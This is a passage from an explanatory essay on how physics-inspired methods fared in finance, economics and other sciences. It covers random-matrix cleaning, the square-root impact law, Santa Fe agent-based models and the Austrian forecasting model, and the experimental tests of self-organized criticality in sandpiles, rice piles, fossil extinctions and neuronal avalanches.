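where N is the number of stocks and T the number of days. The mathematicians Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published this result in 1967. With 400 stocks and 1,600 days, the limits are 0.25 and 2.25. One portfolio can therefore appear nine times as variable as another, even though they are equally risky.

In 1999 two papers in the same volume of *Physical Review Letters* compared real stocks with this benchmark. Laurent Laloux, Pierre Cizeau, Bouchaud and Marc Potters wrote one, *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices*, and Plerou, Gopikrishnan, Stanley and colleagues wrote the other. Most eigenvalues were consistent with noise, but a few were too large. The largest reflects the tendency of all stocks to rise and fall together. With an average correlation of 0.2, for example, the largest eigenvalue for 400 stocks would be about 81, far above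 the benchmark's limit of 2.25.

This suggests a simple way to clean the matrix:

1. Calculate the eigenvalues and the upper limit for pure noise.
2. Keep the eigenvalues above the limit.
3. Replace all the others with their average, which leaves the total variance unchanged.
4. Rebuild the correlation matrix from the new eigenvalues, and set each stock's correlation with itself back to 1.

Cleaning the correlation matrix matters because an investor who minimises risk will favour the portfolios that appear least variable, and many of them appear that way by luck. In the example with 400 stocks, the portfolio that seems safest will be about a third more volatile than estimated, even if returns are normally distributed and the true correlations never change.

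Weak but genuine correlations can produce eigenvalues within the noise range, and the method's averaging removes them. *Signal and Noise in Financial Correlation Matrices* instead uses exact relations between the true and measured eigenvalues to estimate the true ones. Real returns also have fat tails and changing correlations, so the limits of the noise range are only approximate.

### How far finance accepted the work

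Acceptance is strongest among practitioners. According to Sato and Kanazawa, institutional investors use the square-root formula to estimate the cost of large orders. Bouchaud also writes in his column that practitioners widely accept the law, and explains that a trader who wrongly assumes linear impact will trade too much on weak signals and lose money after costs. Capital Fund Management is weak evidence of adoption because Bouchaud is its chairman. Studies using data from Citigroup, AllianceBernstein and BNP Paribas are better evidence that interest extended beyond firms run by physicists.

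Economics and finance journals have also published the work. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the 2006 paper, and the *Journal of Economic Literature* published Axtell and Farmer's review, which lists the understanding of market impact among the "substantial accomplishments" of agent-based models. But Farmer helped create the field he was reviewing, so the review is better evidence that editors and referees found the work respectable than that most economists use it.

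Kyle and Anna Obizhaeva later derived a general formula for impact that includes the square-root law as a special case. *The amazing power of dimensional analysis* (2017) gives a shorter derivation of the law, which assumes that impact depends only on the order size Q, the share price, the trading volume V and the volatility σ. Percentage impact cannot depend on the units of money, shares or time, so it must be a function of Qσ²/V. If a company worth $100 a share pays out $50 a share in cash, its share price still moves by the same number of dollars, so volatility and impact both double in percentage terms. Qσ²/V quadruples when impact doubles, so impact must be proportional to its square root, σ√(Q/V).

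This derivation gives economists a reason to expect the law without accepting any physicist's model of the order book. But it assumes that the speed of trading is irrelevant, which is one of the facts that most need explaining.

Linear impact also remains useful. Over a fixed period, the average price change is roughly proportional to total buying minus total selling. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) tries to reconcile this with the square-root law for individual metaorders. Economists can reasonably keep Kyle's lambda for total order flow, even if it overstates the cost of one investor's large order. Some researchers still regard the square-root law itself as an artefact with no predictive value.

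Random matrix cleaning competes with shrinkage, a method that Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf developed within finance in the early 2000s. Shrinkage pulls noisy estimates towards a simpler pattern. An investor can therefore agree with the physicists that the estimates are noisy but use shrinkage instead of their method.

### Gabaix and the granularity hypothesis

Gabaix has standing in economics and also publishes with physicists. His most influential idea in macroeconomics, the granularity hypothesis, concerns how large firms affect the whole economy. Economists had usually assumed that the separate ups and downs of millions of firms average out. If the sales of a million equal-sized firms each vary independently by 10% a year, their total varies by only 0.01%.

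Real firms differ greatly in size. Suppose the second-largest firm is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third of its size, and so on. The largest of a million firms then accounts for about 7% of all sales, and total sales vary by about 0.9%, which is enough to matter for the business cycle. Gabaix published the idea in *Econometrica* in 2011 and estimated that shocks to the 100 largest American firms explained about a third of the variation in output growth.

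Stanley's group found that growth rates become steadier only slowly as firms get larger. That supports part of this argument, because it means the largest firms still fluctuate enough to affect the total.

The hypothesis is weaker evidence that economists accepted econophysics, because they adopted it from Gabaix, a fellow economist, who published it in one of their own journals. He might also have arrived at it without Stanley's group, since he had published on random growth and city sizes in 1999, before his papers with them on market fluctuations.

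## The Santa Fe Institute and agent-based economics

Research on price impact and noisy correlations gave investors better tools for problems they already had. The physicists and economists who gathered at the Santa Fe Institute had the larger aim of changing how economists model people. Their main tool, the agent-based model, has produced some useful results, but most economists still do not use it.

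### The 1987 meeting

The chemist George Cowan founded the Santa Fe Institute in 1984 with colleagues including the physicists David Pines and Murray Gell-Mann. Many of the founders came from the nearby Los Alamos National Laboratory. They wanted to work on problems that fell between university departments, and some hoped to find laws that govern all complex systems.

Arrow invited about ten economists and Anderson about ten natural scientists to the meeting on economics in September 1987. Citicorp, a bank that had lost heavily on loans to developing countries, helped pay for it. Two theories were then at their most influential in economics. The theory of rational expectations is that people's forecasts are right on average, given how the economy really works. The efficient markets hypothesis is that prices already reflect all available information. Bouchaud reports that Anderson responded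 by asking the economists, "Do you guys really believe that?"

The institute then set up an economics programme under the economist Brian Arthur, and agent-based models became its best-known product. The method was older than the institute, as economists had begun simulating individual households and firms in the late 1950s. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) credits Barbara Bergmann with the first such model of a whole economy based on real data. Her 1974 model had workers, firms, a bank, a government and a central bank, and it could fit American statistics from 1967 to 1970.

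The most famous early example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960s study of segregation, in which he moved two kinds of coins around a chessboard. In a computer version, agents of two colours live on a grid and move if fewer than three of their eight neighbours share their colour. The grid becomes highly segregated, although every agent would be content in a mixed neighbourhood. Axtell and Farmer recount that Schelling met some resistance from economists and published the full model in a new journal of mathematical sociology.

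### An artificial stock market

Arthur, LeBaron, the computer scientist John Holland and two colleagues built the Santa Fe artificial stock market to study why volatility clusters. If markets are efficient and traders have rational expectations, prices should move only when news arrives, so volatility should cluster only if news does. In 1989 the economists David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers examined the 100 largest daily movements of the S&P 500 between 1946 and 1987 and judged that only about a third came with real news. The *New York Times* offered little more than worries about the dollar to explain the largest, the crash of October 1987.

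Traders in the Santa Fe model choose between a bond that pays fixed interest and a stock that pays a varying dividend. If the dividend averages $10 a year and the bond pays 5%, a trader who does not mind risk should pay about $200 for the stock, because $200 in the bond also earns $10 a year. The traders do not know this and instead rely on sets of forecasting rules, each of which applies under certain conditions. Some conditions concern dividends, and others concern recent prices, such as whether the price has been rising. The computer regularly discards rules that forecast badly and replaces them with altered copies and combinations of the successful ones.

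The researchers could also override the learning and give every trader correct beliefs about dividends. The price then stayed close to the stock's value and followed the dividends, as the theory of rational expectations predicts. When the traders had to learn, volatility clustered much as it does in real markets, although past price changes still did little to predict the next one. The traders tended to specialise, some in following trends and others in estimating the stock's value. Volatility rose whenever trend followers became more active.

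This comparison is the model's main strength. The simulated exchange and the dividends were the same in both cases, so the clusters must have come from the learning.

The economists William Brock and Cars Hommes independently got similar results from a much simpler model, in which traders choose among a few fixed strategies. In the form that Choi and Choi (2026) give in *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets*, the share of traders who use strategy h in the next period is

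n_h = e^(β·Π_h) / Σ_j e^(β·Π_j)

where Π_h is the strategy's recent profit, the sum covers all the strategies, and β measures how readily traders switch. If there are two strategies and one has earned one unit more than the other, it attracts 62% of traders when β is 0.5 and 99% when β is 5. With a high β, traders switch almost all at once, and prices can become chaotic.

Neither model proves that real volatility comes from switching between strategies. In 2012 Stefan Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos modelled a market without trend followers, and volatility still clustered once investors could buy with borrowed money. A fall in prices forced indebted investors to sell, which pushed prices down further. Two different mechanisms therefore produce the same pattern, and so does an ARCH model, which contains no traders. Axtell and Farmer cite a stricter test, a 2016 comparison in which a descendant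 of these models, by Reiner Franke and Frank Westerhoff, fitted market data substantially better than standard extensions of ARCH.

### El Farol and the minority game

Arthur's other well-known model concerns El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. In Shalizi's version, 100 people like to go there, but if more than 40 turn up on the same night, everyone who went would have been happier at home. Each person decides whether to go without knowing what the others will do.

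No single forecast can be right if everyone believes it. If everyone expects a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, but if everyone expects a crowd, nobody goes. Arthur gave his agents different rules of thumb for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week", and let each agent rely on whichever of its rules had been working best. With enough variety in the rules, attendance settled around the number the bar could comfortably hold. Game theory gives a similar answer if everyone goes with a probability of about 60%, but Arthur's agents reached that level of attendance without calculating the probability.

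The physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified this into the minority game in 1997. An odd number of agents choose 0 or 1, and those in the minority win. Each agent remembers which side won the last m rounds and looks up its next choice in a table. If m is 3, there are eight possible histories and therefore 2^8 = 256 possible tables. In most versions, each agent has a few tables and uses the one that would have won most often so far.

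The game attracted physicists because its mathematics resembles that of disordered magnets, which they already knew how to analyse. They worked out, for example, which length of memory makes the group as a whole most successful. Some claimed that their results applied to financial markets and traffic congestion.

Shalizi objected that psychologists and experimental economists had extensively studied how people choose in competitive situations, and that people behave nothing like agents with look-up tables. Nobody had even checked whether the tables produce roughly the same behaviour as a more realistic model. He considered the whole literature a mathematical curiosity at best.

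Bouchaud, by contrast, ranks the minority game among the most successful models in econophysics. He classes it as a metaphorical model, one that illustrates a mechanism without relying on plausible assumptions. That is a fair defence of the game as a demonstration that competing learners can produce complicated collective behaviour, but claims about real markets still need evidence that traders learn in a similar way.

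Some modellers have since used such evidence, including Mikhail Anufriev and Hommes, who based their agents' rules on how people behaved in laboratory markets. But in a 2021 review, *Advances in the agent-based modeling of economic and social behavior*, Steinbacher, Raddant and colleagues wrote that behavioural economics had only recently connected with computational work.

### Forecasts for NASDAQ and Austria

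People can also come to trust a model because it predicts something its builders do not yet know. In the late 1990s American regulators ordered the NASDAQ stock exchange to quote prices in cents instead of eighths and sixteenths of a dollar. The smallest price change would fall from 6.25 cents to one cent. The exchange, which had recently faced a lawsuit over collusion, wanted to know whether this would disrupt trading. It could not tell from past data, because NASDAQ had never traded in cents.

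NASDAQ commissioned an agent-based model, which took most of a year to build. The modellers reproduced the exchange's rules for handling different kinds of orders and calibrated the model with NASDAQ's private data. According to Axtell and Farmer, most of the model's predictions came true after the change. This is good evidence that such a model can help with a practical decision, though Axtell and Farmer rely on an account by Vincent Darley and Alexander Outkin, who worked on the model.

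A whole economy is a harder target. Critics had long complained that agent-based models have so many adjustable parameters that they can match any pattern in past data. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, responded by taking most parameters directly from official statistics and testing the model on data it had not seen. Their model of Austria has one agent for each of its roughly 8.8 million inhabitants and more than half a million businesses, in 62 industries. In every simulated quarter:

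1. Agents forecast growth and inflation with a simple rule, in which the next value depends only on the current one. They re-estimate the rule as new data come in.
2. Firms borrow, hire workers and produce goods.
3. Buyers choose sellers at random, but are more likely to pick large or cheap ones.
4. The computer updates everyone's accounts.

Poledna and colleagues ran the model 500 times from each of 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019, simulating up to three years ahead, and used the average of each set of runs as the forecast. They compared these forecasts with those from two standard methods. A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts each economic variable from the recent values of all of them. A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which many central banks use, derives the economy's path from households and firms that plan ahead rationally. The agent-based model was competitive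 with both, and Poledna and colleagues believe it was the first agent-based model to achieve this.

*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) compares one version of this model with forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and with Jaraiz's own, much smaller agent-based model. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, in forecasts of Austria's annual growth.

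| Forecast | All years, 2011–2019 | Five "normal" years |
|---|---|---|
| Poledna and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| IMF | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Jaraiz | 1.22 | 0.42 |

The comparison with the IMF is unfair because this version of the Austrian model received the paths of exports, imports and government spending as inputs, while the IMF had to forecast them. Exports are equivalent to about half of Austria's output. The tests against VAR and DSGE models are better evidence because the Austrian model did not receive these inputs in them, and they show that it is about as good as standard methods.

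Jaraiz's model has only about 2,000 workers and takes nearly all its information from a single table of what each industry buys from the others. He concludes that such tables contain much more information about future growth than economists usually extract. But predicting 2% growth every year would have given an error of 0.54 in the "normal" years, not much worse than the model's 0.42. The model overestimated German growth by an average of 3.7 points a year.

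*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) extended the Austrian model to 38 countries and improved its accuracy, but neither version predicted Austrian investment well between 2015 and 2018.

### Why economists were slow to adopt the method

The economist Michael Makowsky had worked on agent-based models for about ten years when he wrote *Why Agent-Based Modeling Never Happened in Economics* (2022) for the blog Economist Writing Every Day. He blames the modellers for much of the failure. Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996) showed recognisable markets emerging from a short computer program. Makowsky found it impressive, but says it was followed mostly by more books and articles about how the method would revolutionise economics, and that years later enthusiasts were still citing the same two or three models.

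Bad models were also easy to make. A beginner can learn NetLogo, a popular program for writing such simulations, in a week. Early in Makowsky's career, journals asked him to review at least 100 papers with agent-based models, and he was not sure that any were good. He admits that the journals probably did not send him the best ones. Many papers described their results at length but barely described the rules that produced them.

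Leaving out a model's rules is a serious fault, because even a minor rule can determine the result. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated players on a grid who could cooperate with their neighbours or exploit them. All the players updated their choices at the same instant, and cooperation survived in shifting patterns. A year later Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance showed that cooperation collapsed when the players updated at different times.

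Makowsky gives most weight to a change within economics. Cheap computing made simulations possible, but it also made data cheap. By 2010 economists were less interested in new theories than in measuring the effect of one thing on another. An agent-based model typically produces a pattern to compare with the data, rather than one clear prediction to test. Choi and Choi's review supports him on this point. Of the six models whose testing they examine in detail, only the Austrian one had forecast data that its builders had not used.

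He also suggests that the method spread faster in fields with few formal models, as mobile phones did in places with few landlines. That cannot be the whole explanation, because traffic engineers already had equations borrowed from fluid dynamics and epidemiologists had equations for the spread of disease, yet both adopted agent-based models. Axtell and Farmer write that other kinds of model are now rare in traffic research. Ease of testing probably matters more. An engineer can soon find out whether a simulation is wrong by counting the cars on a road, whereas an economist may have to wait years for the next recession to test one.

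In 2012 the economist Steven Durlauf raised a different doubt, arguing that neither complexity economics nor agent-based modelling "fundamentally affect[s] policy evaluation" (quoted by Axtell and Farmer). He was an insider who had co-edited the institute's second volume on the economy as a complex system in 1997. The NASDAQ model is a narrow counterexample, because it concerned a single exchange with precise rules. Proposals for whole economies are harder to check. For example, Poledna and Thurner found in a simulation that a tax on transactions that endanger other banks would nearly eliminate the risk of cascading failures. No government has introduced such a tax, so the finding is untested in practice, and real banks might find ways to avoid the tax that the simulated ones did not.

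Advocates put more of the blame on economists. Bouchaud writes that economists' "inflexible insistence" on rational expectations and efficient markets made conversation with physicists difficult for many years, and that they have been slow to accept simulation as a proper way to do science. Makowsky agrees that abandoning equilibrium made it hard to get the models accepted. But he also recalls that when he presented an agent-based model of religious divisions, an audience member angrily objected, "This isn't agent-based modeling, this is economics!" Some supporters evidently wanted the method to replace economics, which was unlikely to win over economists.

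Agent-based models also do not require anyone to reject mainstream theory. Brancaccio, Gallegati and Giammetti (2021), in *Neoclassical influences in agent-based literature*, examined 90 of the most-cited papers on the method in economics and found the influence of mainstream theory in 61% of them. They defined influence broadly, counting papers that treat the standard equilibrium only as an ideal for comparison. They also found that the influence declined after the financial crisis. Gallegati, one of the four economists who criticised econophysics in 2006, was the most prolific author in their data.

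### The mainstream's own heterogeneous agents

Santa Fe economists had long complained that standard macroeconomic models represent all households as a single average household. Mainstream economists came to see this as a problem too, but most of them solved it with their own methods. In heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian (HANK) models, households still have rational expectations, but they differ in income and wealth, so a tax cut can affect rich and poor households differently.

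This combination is hard to compute. Future wages and interest rates depend on how much everyone else saves, so a rational household would have to forecast the entire distribution of wealth. In 1998 Per Krusell and Anthony Smith found that households could forecast almost perfectly by tracking only average wealth. According to Poledna and colleagues, most HANK models still build on their framework. The agents in the Austrian model avoid the problem by extrapolating from recent growth and inflation, without a model of how the economy works.

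HANK models let economists study inequality without giving up familiar theory, which weakened one of the main arguments for agent-based models. The remaining difference is over expectations, and some mainstream economists now share the critics' objections to rational expectations. In *Where economics is heading*, Marco Pangallo describes a workshop in Paris at which Benjamin Moll of the London School of Economics argued that rational expectations in HANK models are unrealistic and a computational nightmare. Pangallo has an interest in the outcome because he works for Macrocosm, a company that Farmer founded to sell agent-based modelling. But Moll is a leading developer of HANK models, so his criticism is harder to dismiss.

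### The position in 2026

In their 2025 survey for the *Journal of Economic Literature*, Axtell and Farmer concede that agent-based modelling "is not widely used in mainstream economics" and present it mostly as a complement to conventional models. They consider simulations that take individual behaviour from detailed data the most promising, but say such work is still at an early stage.

Central banks have shown more interest in agent-based models than most economics departments have. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank have built them to study risks to the financial system. The Bank of Canada and the Bank of Italy have worked on descendants of the Austrian model. One study with the Canadian version attributed the inflation that followed the pandemic first to the cost of inputs, then to expectations of further inflation, and finally to demand from other firms as the economy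 reopened. Hommes, a co-author of the Austrian model, has worked at the Bank of Canada, which may partly explain the bank's interest. A bank that builds a model does not necessarily use it to set interest rates.

Hommes and Poledna have since developed a model for forecasting crises in the euro area. In their abstract, quoted on the blog Unassuming Economist, they argue that DSGE models usually have to approximate the economy as if it stayed close to a steady state, which suppresses the feedback that causes crises. Any forecasting advantage of agent-based models should therefore appear in crises rather than in ordinary years.

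Participants in the Paris workshop, which Bouchaud organised with Gabaix, discussed a direct way to compare agent-based and conventional models. Researchers would publish detailed accounts of a country's economy over several years, and a shared leaderboard would rank the models by how well they predicted those accounts.

Makowsky returned to the subject in December 2025 with *Part II: Why agent-based modeling could happen in economics*. He still thinks nobody knows how to model an entire economy from the ground up. He would rather see a model with simple rules and a million agents that invent their own strategies, much as the program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. He writes that such a model would almost certainly not reproduce the real world, but it might suggest theories no economist has thought of.

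Other researchers use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as the agents. This offers a new answer to Shalizi's objection, because these models have learned from vast amounts of human writing and may act more like people than a look-up table does. In experiments that Choi and Choi review, the models showed a human-like concern for fairness and produced herd behaviour in a simulated stock market. But small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high simulated firms kept their prices, and the same instructions can lead to different choices on different runs. Most of these experiments date from 2022 to 2024, so they are weak evidence of how newer models would behave.

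Correcting the agents with human data may help. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment that measured a fall of 0.60 percentage points among people. Simulated agents, adjusted with human data from only 10% of the regions, produced a fall of 0.65 points for regions not used in the adjustment. This suggests that such agents could make experiments cheaper. Simulating an economy is harder, because the agents respond to one another and small errors in their behaviour can accumulate.

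## Self-organized criticality and its experimental tests

In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed self-organized criticality to explain why power laws and similar patterns appear throughout nature. This was a far more general aim than that of an agent-based model, which usually describes one market or one economy. Unlike most big ideas in complexity science, self-organized criticality could be tested with a pile of sand, and the first tests went badly for the theory.

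### The sandpile model

An experimenter has to tune a fluid to its critical point, but Bak and colleagues argued that some systems get to one by themselves, as long as something drives them slowly. Their best-known example is a computer model of a sandpile on a square grid:

1. Drop one grain on a randomly chosen site.
2. If any site has four or more grains, it topples, and one grain moves to each of its four neighbours. Grains that cross the edge of the grid are lost.
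3. Continue until every site has fewer than four grains. All these topplings together make up one avalanche.
4. Only then drop the next grain.

The table follows a single grain on a 3 × 3 grid, with sites that are about to topple in bold.

| Step | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Grains lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grain lands | 1 2 3 | 2 3 3 | 0 2 1 | |
| Grain lands in the centre | 1 2 3 | 2 **4** 3 | 0 2 1 | |
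| Centre topples | 1 3 3 | 3 0 **4** | 0 3 1 | 0 |
| Right-hand site topples | 1 3 **4** | 3 1 0 | 0 3 2 | 1 |
| Top right corner topples | 1 **4** 0 | 3 1 1 | 0 3 2 | 2 |
| Top middle site topples | 2 0 1 | 3 2 1 | 0 3 2 | 1 |

One grain caused four topplings. If it had landed in the bottom left corner, it would have caused none.

On a large grid, a single grain can set off an avalanche that crosses the whole pile. When the grid holds few grains, avalanches are small and rarely reach the edge, so grains accumulate. When it holds many, large avalanches carry grains off the edge. The average number of grains per site therefore settles by itself, at 2.125 on a large grid. At that average, most sites are not about to topple, but avalanches come in all sizes, and Bak and colleagues reported that the sizes follow a power law.

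Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues (2015), in *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*, credit J. I. Katz with independently inventing the same model in 1986 to describe earthquakes.

### What Bak claimed

Bak and colleagues originally wanted to explain fractals and 1/f noise. Fractals are shapes that look similar at every magnification, as coastlines do. In 1/f noise, a signal's power is inversely proportional to the frequency f, so slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. Other physicists soon found that the sandpile's noise was closer to 1/f², but by then Bak was making a broader claim. In 1989 he and Kan Chen published a paper whose entire abstract was "Fractals in nature originate from self-organized critical dynamical processes."

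Bak and others later argued that earthquakes, extinctions, markets and brains are in a self-organized critical state. The comparison with earthquakes is easy to see because strain builds up slowly in the Earth's crust, a fault slips when the strain passes a threshold, and the slip adds strain to neighbouring faults. In 1994 the economists José Scheinkman and Michael Woodford used the idea in the *American Economic Review* to explain how small shocks to separate industries might add up to fluctuations in the whole economy.

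If the claim is right, a catastrophe does not need a large cause, because a single falling grain can move one site or thousands. Bak and Tang concluded that there was "virtually no hope for ever making specific predictions" of earthquakes. Sornette's theory of financial crashes implies nearly the opposite. In his theory, markets give warning signs as they approach a critical point, whereas a self-organized critical system is always at one. Bak later stressed that earthquakes cluster in time and space, which allows forecasts of their probability.

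In their review, Watkins and colleagues take the core claim to be that some systems tune themselves to a phase transition. They describe two broader ideas as long known to be wrong: that this process causes all fractals, and that it causes all power laws. Many readers understood Bak to mean the first, or even the second. It is hard to blame the readers entirely, given the 1989 abstract. Bak's popular book *How Nature Works* (1996) also discussed word frequencies alongside solar flares.

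### Sand and rice

Heinrich Jaeger, Chu-heng Liu and Sidney Nagel tested the idea on real piles in *Relaxation at the angle of repose* (1989). They partly filled a semicircular drum with glass beads or rough aluminium oxide grains and turned it to steepen the surface. The avalanches did not follow a power law. In piles like these, large avalanches tend to come at fairly regular intervals.

Real sand starts to slide at one angle and stops only at a shallower one. Unlike grains in the sandpile model, its moving grains have momentum and knock others loose, so an avalanche usually continues until it has reset the whole surface.

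Held and colleagues followed the model's rules more closely in *Experimental study of critical mass fluctuations in an evolving sandpile* (1990). They built a pile, dropped single grains on it, and recorded the size of every avalanche. Small piles behaved as the theory predicts, but large ones did not. The gap between the two angles could explain this difference. With a gap of two degrees, the steeper and shallower surfaces of a slope 30 grains long are only about one grain apart, so the gap hardly affects a small pile. Another group later found a power law in piles of every size, but in larger piles most of the sand left in big, regular avalanches that did not fit it.

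Watkins and colleagues reply that the word "sandpile" was only a memory aid, and that the first papers also discussed coupled pendulums. This is partly fair, but Bak and colleagues had claimed that the critical state is robust. If most details are irrelevant, as their theory predicts, a little momentum should not have prevented the critical state.

Experiments with rice were more successful. Frette, Christensen, Malthe-Sørenssen and colleagues (1996), in *Avalanche dynamics in a pile of rice*, compared piles of different kinds of rice and found self-organized criticality with long grains but not with rounder ones. They concluded that the outcome depends on how the moving grains lose energy. A long grain tends to slide and catch on its neighbours, so it stops quickly, whereas a rounder one can roll and pick up speed.

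This experiment was the first good laboratory evidence for the core claim, but it also counted against the broader ones. Physicists had hoped that self-organized critical systems would be as insensitive to detail as fluids near a critical point, yet here whether criticality appeared at all depended on the shape of the grain. Frette and colleagues wrote that the phenomenon was "not as 'universal'" as physicists had first supposed.

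Later work strengthened the case for self-organized criticality in rice piles. Aegerter, Lőrincz and colleagues, in *Experimental study of self organized criticality on a three dimensional pile*, found that avalanche sizes followed a power law up to a maximum that depended on the size of the pile as expected. In a truly critical pile, only its edges limit an avalanche, so the largest avalanches should grow as a fixed power of the pile's width. Checking this relationship is a stricter test than looking for a power law alone.

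Even the original sandpile model has trouble with this test. Physicists have not determined how its avalanches scale, despite decades of ever larger simulations. A popular forest-fire model turned out not to scale properly either. The best theoretical examples are now the Oslo model, which the rice experiments inspired, and the Manna model, in which toppling sites send grains to randomly chosen neighbours. These two models have the same exponents, so universality holds for a family of models, though it fails for grains in general.

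### Extinctions in the fossil record

In 1993 Bak and Kim Sneppen applied the idea to evolution. Their model arranges species in a ring and gives each a random fitness between 0 and 1. At every step, it gives new random values to the least fit species and its two neighbours, because a change in one species alters the conditions for those around it. Eventually almost every species has a fitness above about 0.67, and further changes come in bursts of all sizes. *Self-Organization of Complex Systems* (1999) suggests that mass extinctions are bursts of this kind, in which the death of one species causes the death of others, as one sliding grain can dislodge others in a rice pile.

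The way the physicists presented the model made it harder for biologists to like. In a 1995 paper introducing it to them, the physicists wrote that no theory had derived the consequences of Darwin's principles for evolution on the largest scale, and that they were responding to the challenge. Bak later published a piece called "Is biology too difficult for biologists?" Watkins and colleagues report that some scientists saw self-organized criticality as an attempted "hostile takeover" of their fields. Cosma Shalizi and Bill Tozier answered with a parody, "A simple model of the evolution of simple models of evolution".

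Newman (1996), in *Self-organized criticality, evolution and the fossil extinction record*, used marine fossil data to test whether extinction sizes follow a power law. A histogram of the sizes was too noisy to tell, so Newman simulated how long groups of related species would survive if the sizes did follow a power law, and adjusted the exponent until the results matched the fossils. The best fit was a tail exponent of 1.0 ± 0.2, which agreed with an earlier model by Ricard Solé in which species drive each other extinct.

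But Newman then showed that one can get the same power law without any interaction between species:

1. Give each species a random tolerance for stress, between 0 and 1.
2. In each period, draw a random level of stress, with severe stress much rarer than mild stress. Every species whose tolerance is below that level dies out.
3. Replace the dead species with new ones.
4. Give a small fraction of all species new random tolerances, to represent evolution between disasters.

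Without the last step, only hardy species would remain and the model would come to a halt. The stress could be a meteorite, a change in sea level or a new competitor. Extinction sizes follow a power law for many different distributions of stress, although the exponent varies. A power law in the fossil record therefore gives almost no information about whether evolution is in a critical state, a result that Newman called "perhaps slightly disheartening".

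Even the power law is uncertain. In their 1999 review *Models of Extinction*, Newman and Palmer found that an exponential distribution fits counts of extinct marine families about as well.

Another piece of evidence came from a mistake in the analysis. Solé and colleagues reported in 1997 that the extinction rate fluctuates like 1/f noise, which would imply that extinctions hundreds of millions of years apart are related. Palaeontologists date extinctions only to geological stages, which last from about one to 20 million years, and the team filled the gaps with straight lines between the data points. *Power spectra of extinction in the fossil record* explains that this interpolation, combined with a standard way of measuring correlations, appears to produce 1/f noise whatever the data are. Solé checked this independently and agreed.

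Most palaeontologists attribute extinctions to external causes, such as the impact at the end of the Cretaceous. This view has some statistical support, since different groups of marine invertebrates tended to suffer at the same times. According to *Simple models of evolution and extinction* (1999), Newman's model fits this view better than Bak and Sneppen's does. However, mass extinctions account for only about 35% of the families that died out, and the causes of the rest are unclear. Interactions between species may well explain some of those smaller extinctions, but the distribution of extinction sizes cannot show whether they do.

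### Neuronal avalanches

Self-organized criticality has lasted best in neuroscience. In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded electrical activity in cultured rat cortex with arrays of up to 60 electrodes. The activity came in bursts, now called neuronal avalanches. The chance that a burst involved s electrodes fell roughly as s^(−3/2), up to the size of the array. Activity at one electrode led, on average, to activity at one other.

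Both results are what one would expect from a critical branching process. Suppose each active site activates σ others on average. If σ is below 1, the average burst involves

1 + σ + σ² + … = 1/(1 − σ)

activations. That is 2 if σ is 0.5, and 100 if σ is 0.99. If σ is above 1, activity can grow without limit. At exactly 1, bursts have no typical size, and their distribution is a power law with the exponent that Beggs and Plenz measured.

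Neuroscientists also had a reason to expect evolution to favour this state, whereas nobody has a comparable argument for why a pile of sand should be critical. If σ is too low, signals die out before they travel far, and if it is too high, every signal activates the whole network and information about its origin is lost.

Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra set out the main objections in *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (2026). Later experiments found exponents other than 3/2. The exponent often depends on how researchers divide the recording into time intervals and how strong a signal they count as activity. An exponent of 3/2 is also not unique to critical networks. Newman and Palmer point out that if species join and leave a genus at random, at equal rates, the lifetimes of genera follow a power law with the same exponent.

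Researchers responded by looking for relations between several exponents. Suppose the probability of a burst of size s falls as s^(−a), the probability of a burst of duration T falls as T^(−b), and the average size of a burst grows as T^γ. Theory predicts that

(b − 1) / (a − 1) = γ

and some researchers treated agreement with this formula as a test of criticality. It is weaker than it looks. If longer bursts are reliably larger, the chance of exceeding a duration T must equal the chance of exceeding the corresponding size, T^γ. The first falls as T^(−(b−1)) and the second as T^(−γ(a−1)), so the formula follows from simple algebra. In 2017 Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe showed that systems that are not critical can satisfy it.

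Beggs replied in 2022 that such counterexamples lack features that any explanation of real brains needs. He argued that the power laws should come from neurons acting together, activity should be correlated over long periods, and the state should help the network process information. These requirements are sensible, but they narrow the list of possible explanations without proving that the brain is critical.

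Better evidence comes from experiments that disturb the system. Clayton Haldeman and Beggs used chemicals to make cultured cortex more or less excitable, and either change moved the avalanche sizes away from a power law. Another group deprived animals of vision in one eye. This disrupted the power law in the visual cortex, but the power law returned over about a day. The recovery looks like self-tuning, the part of the theory that researchers cannot test by plotting avalanche sizes.

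Sipling and colleagues have another explanation, based on memory. Neurons use up energy and chemical supplies when they fire and replenish them slowly, so the levels of these supplies reflect past activity. In simulations, this memory produces power laws over a wide range of conditions, even when the system is not near a critical point. The delay in recovery would then be the time the memory takes to build up again. To test this, they propose slowing the energy supply of cultured neurons with a drug, 2-deoxyglucose. If the neurons are near a critical point, the power law should soon become an exponential distribution, but if memory is responsible, it should persist over a wide range of doses.

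This would be a good test because the two theories predict different results. Until someone carries it out, the evidence for the rival theory comes mostly from simulations, several by the same researchers.

Neuroscientists have accepted criticality as a hypothesis worth testing, but not as an established fact about the brain. In 2025 Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew argued in the journal *Neuron* that criticality is a set point to which healthy brains return, while the review *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) still described the evidence as particularly hard to assess. Physicists continue to build on the idea in papers such as *Hierarchical organization of critical brain dynamics* (2026) and *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons* (2026).

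### What other fields kept

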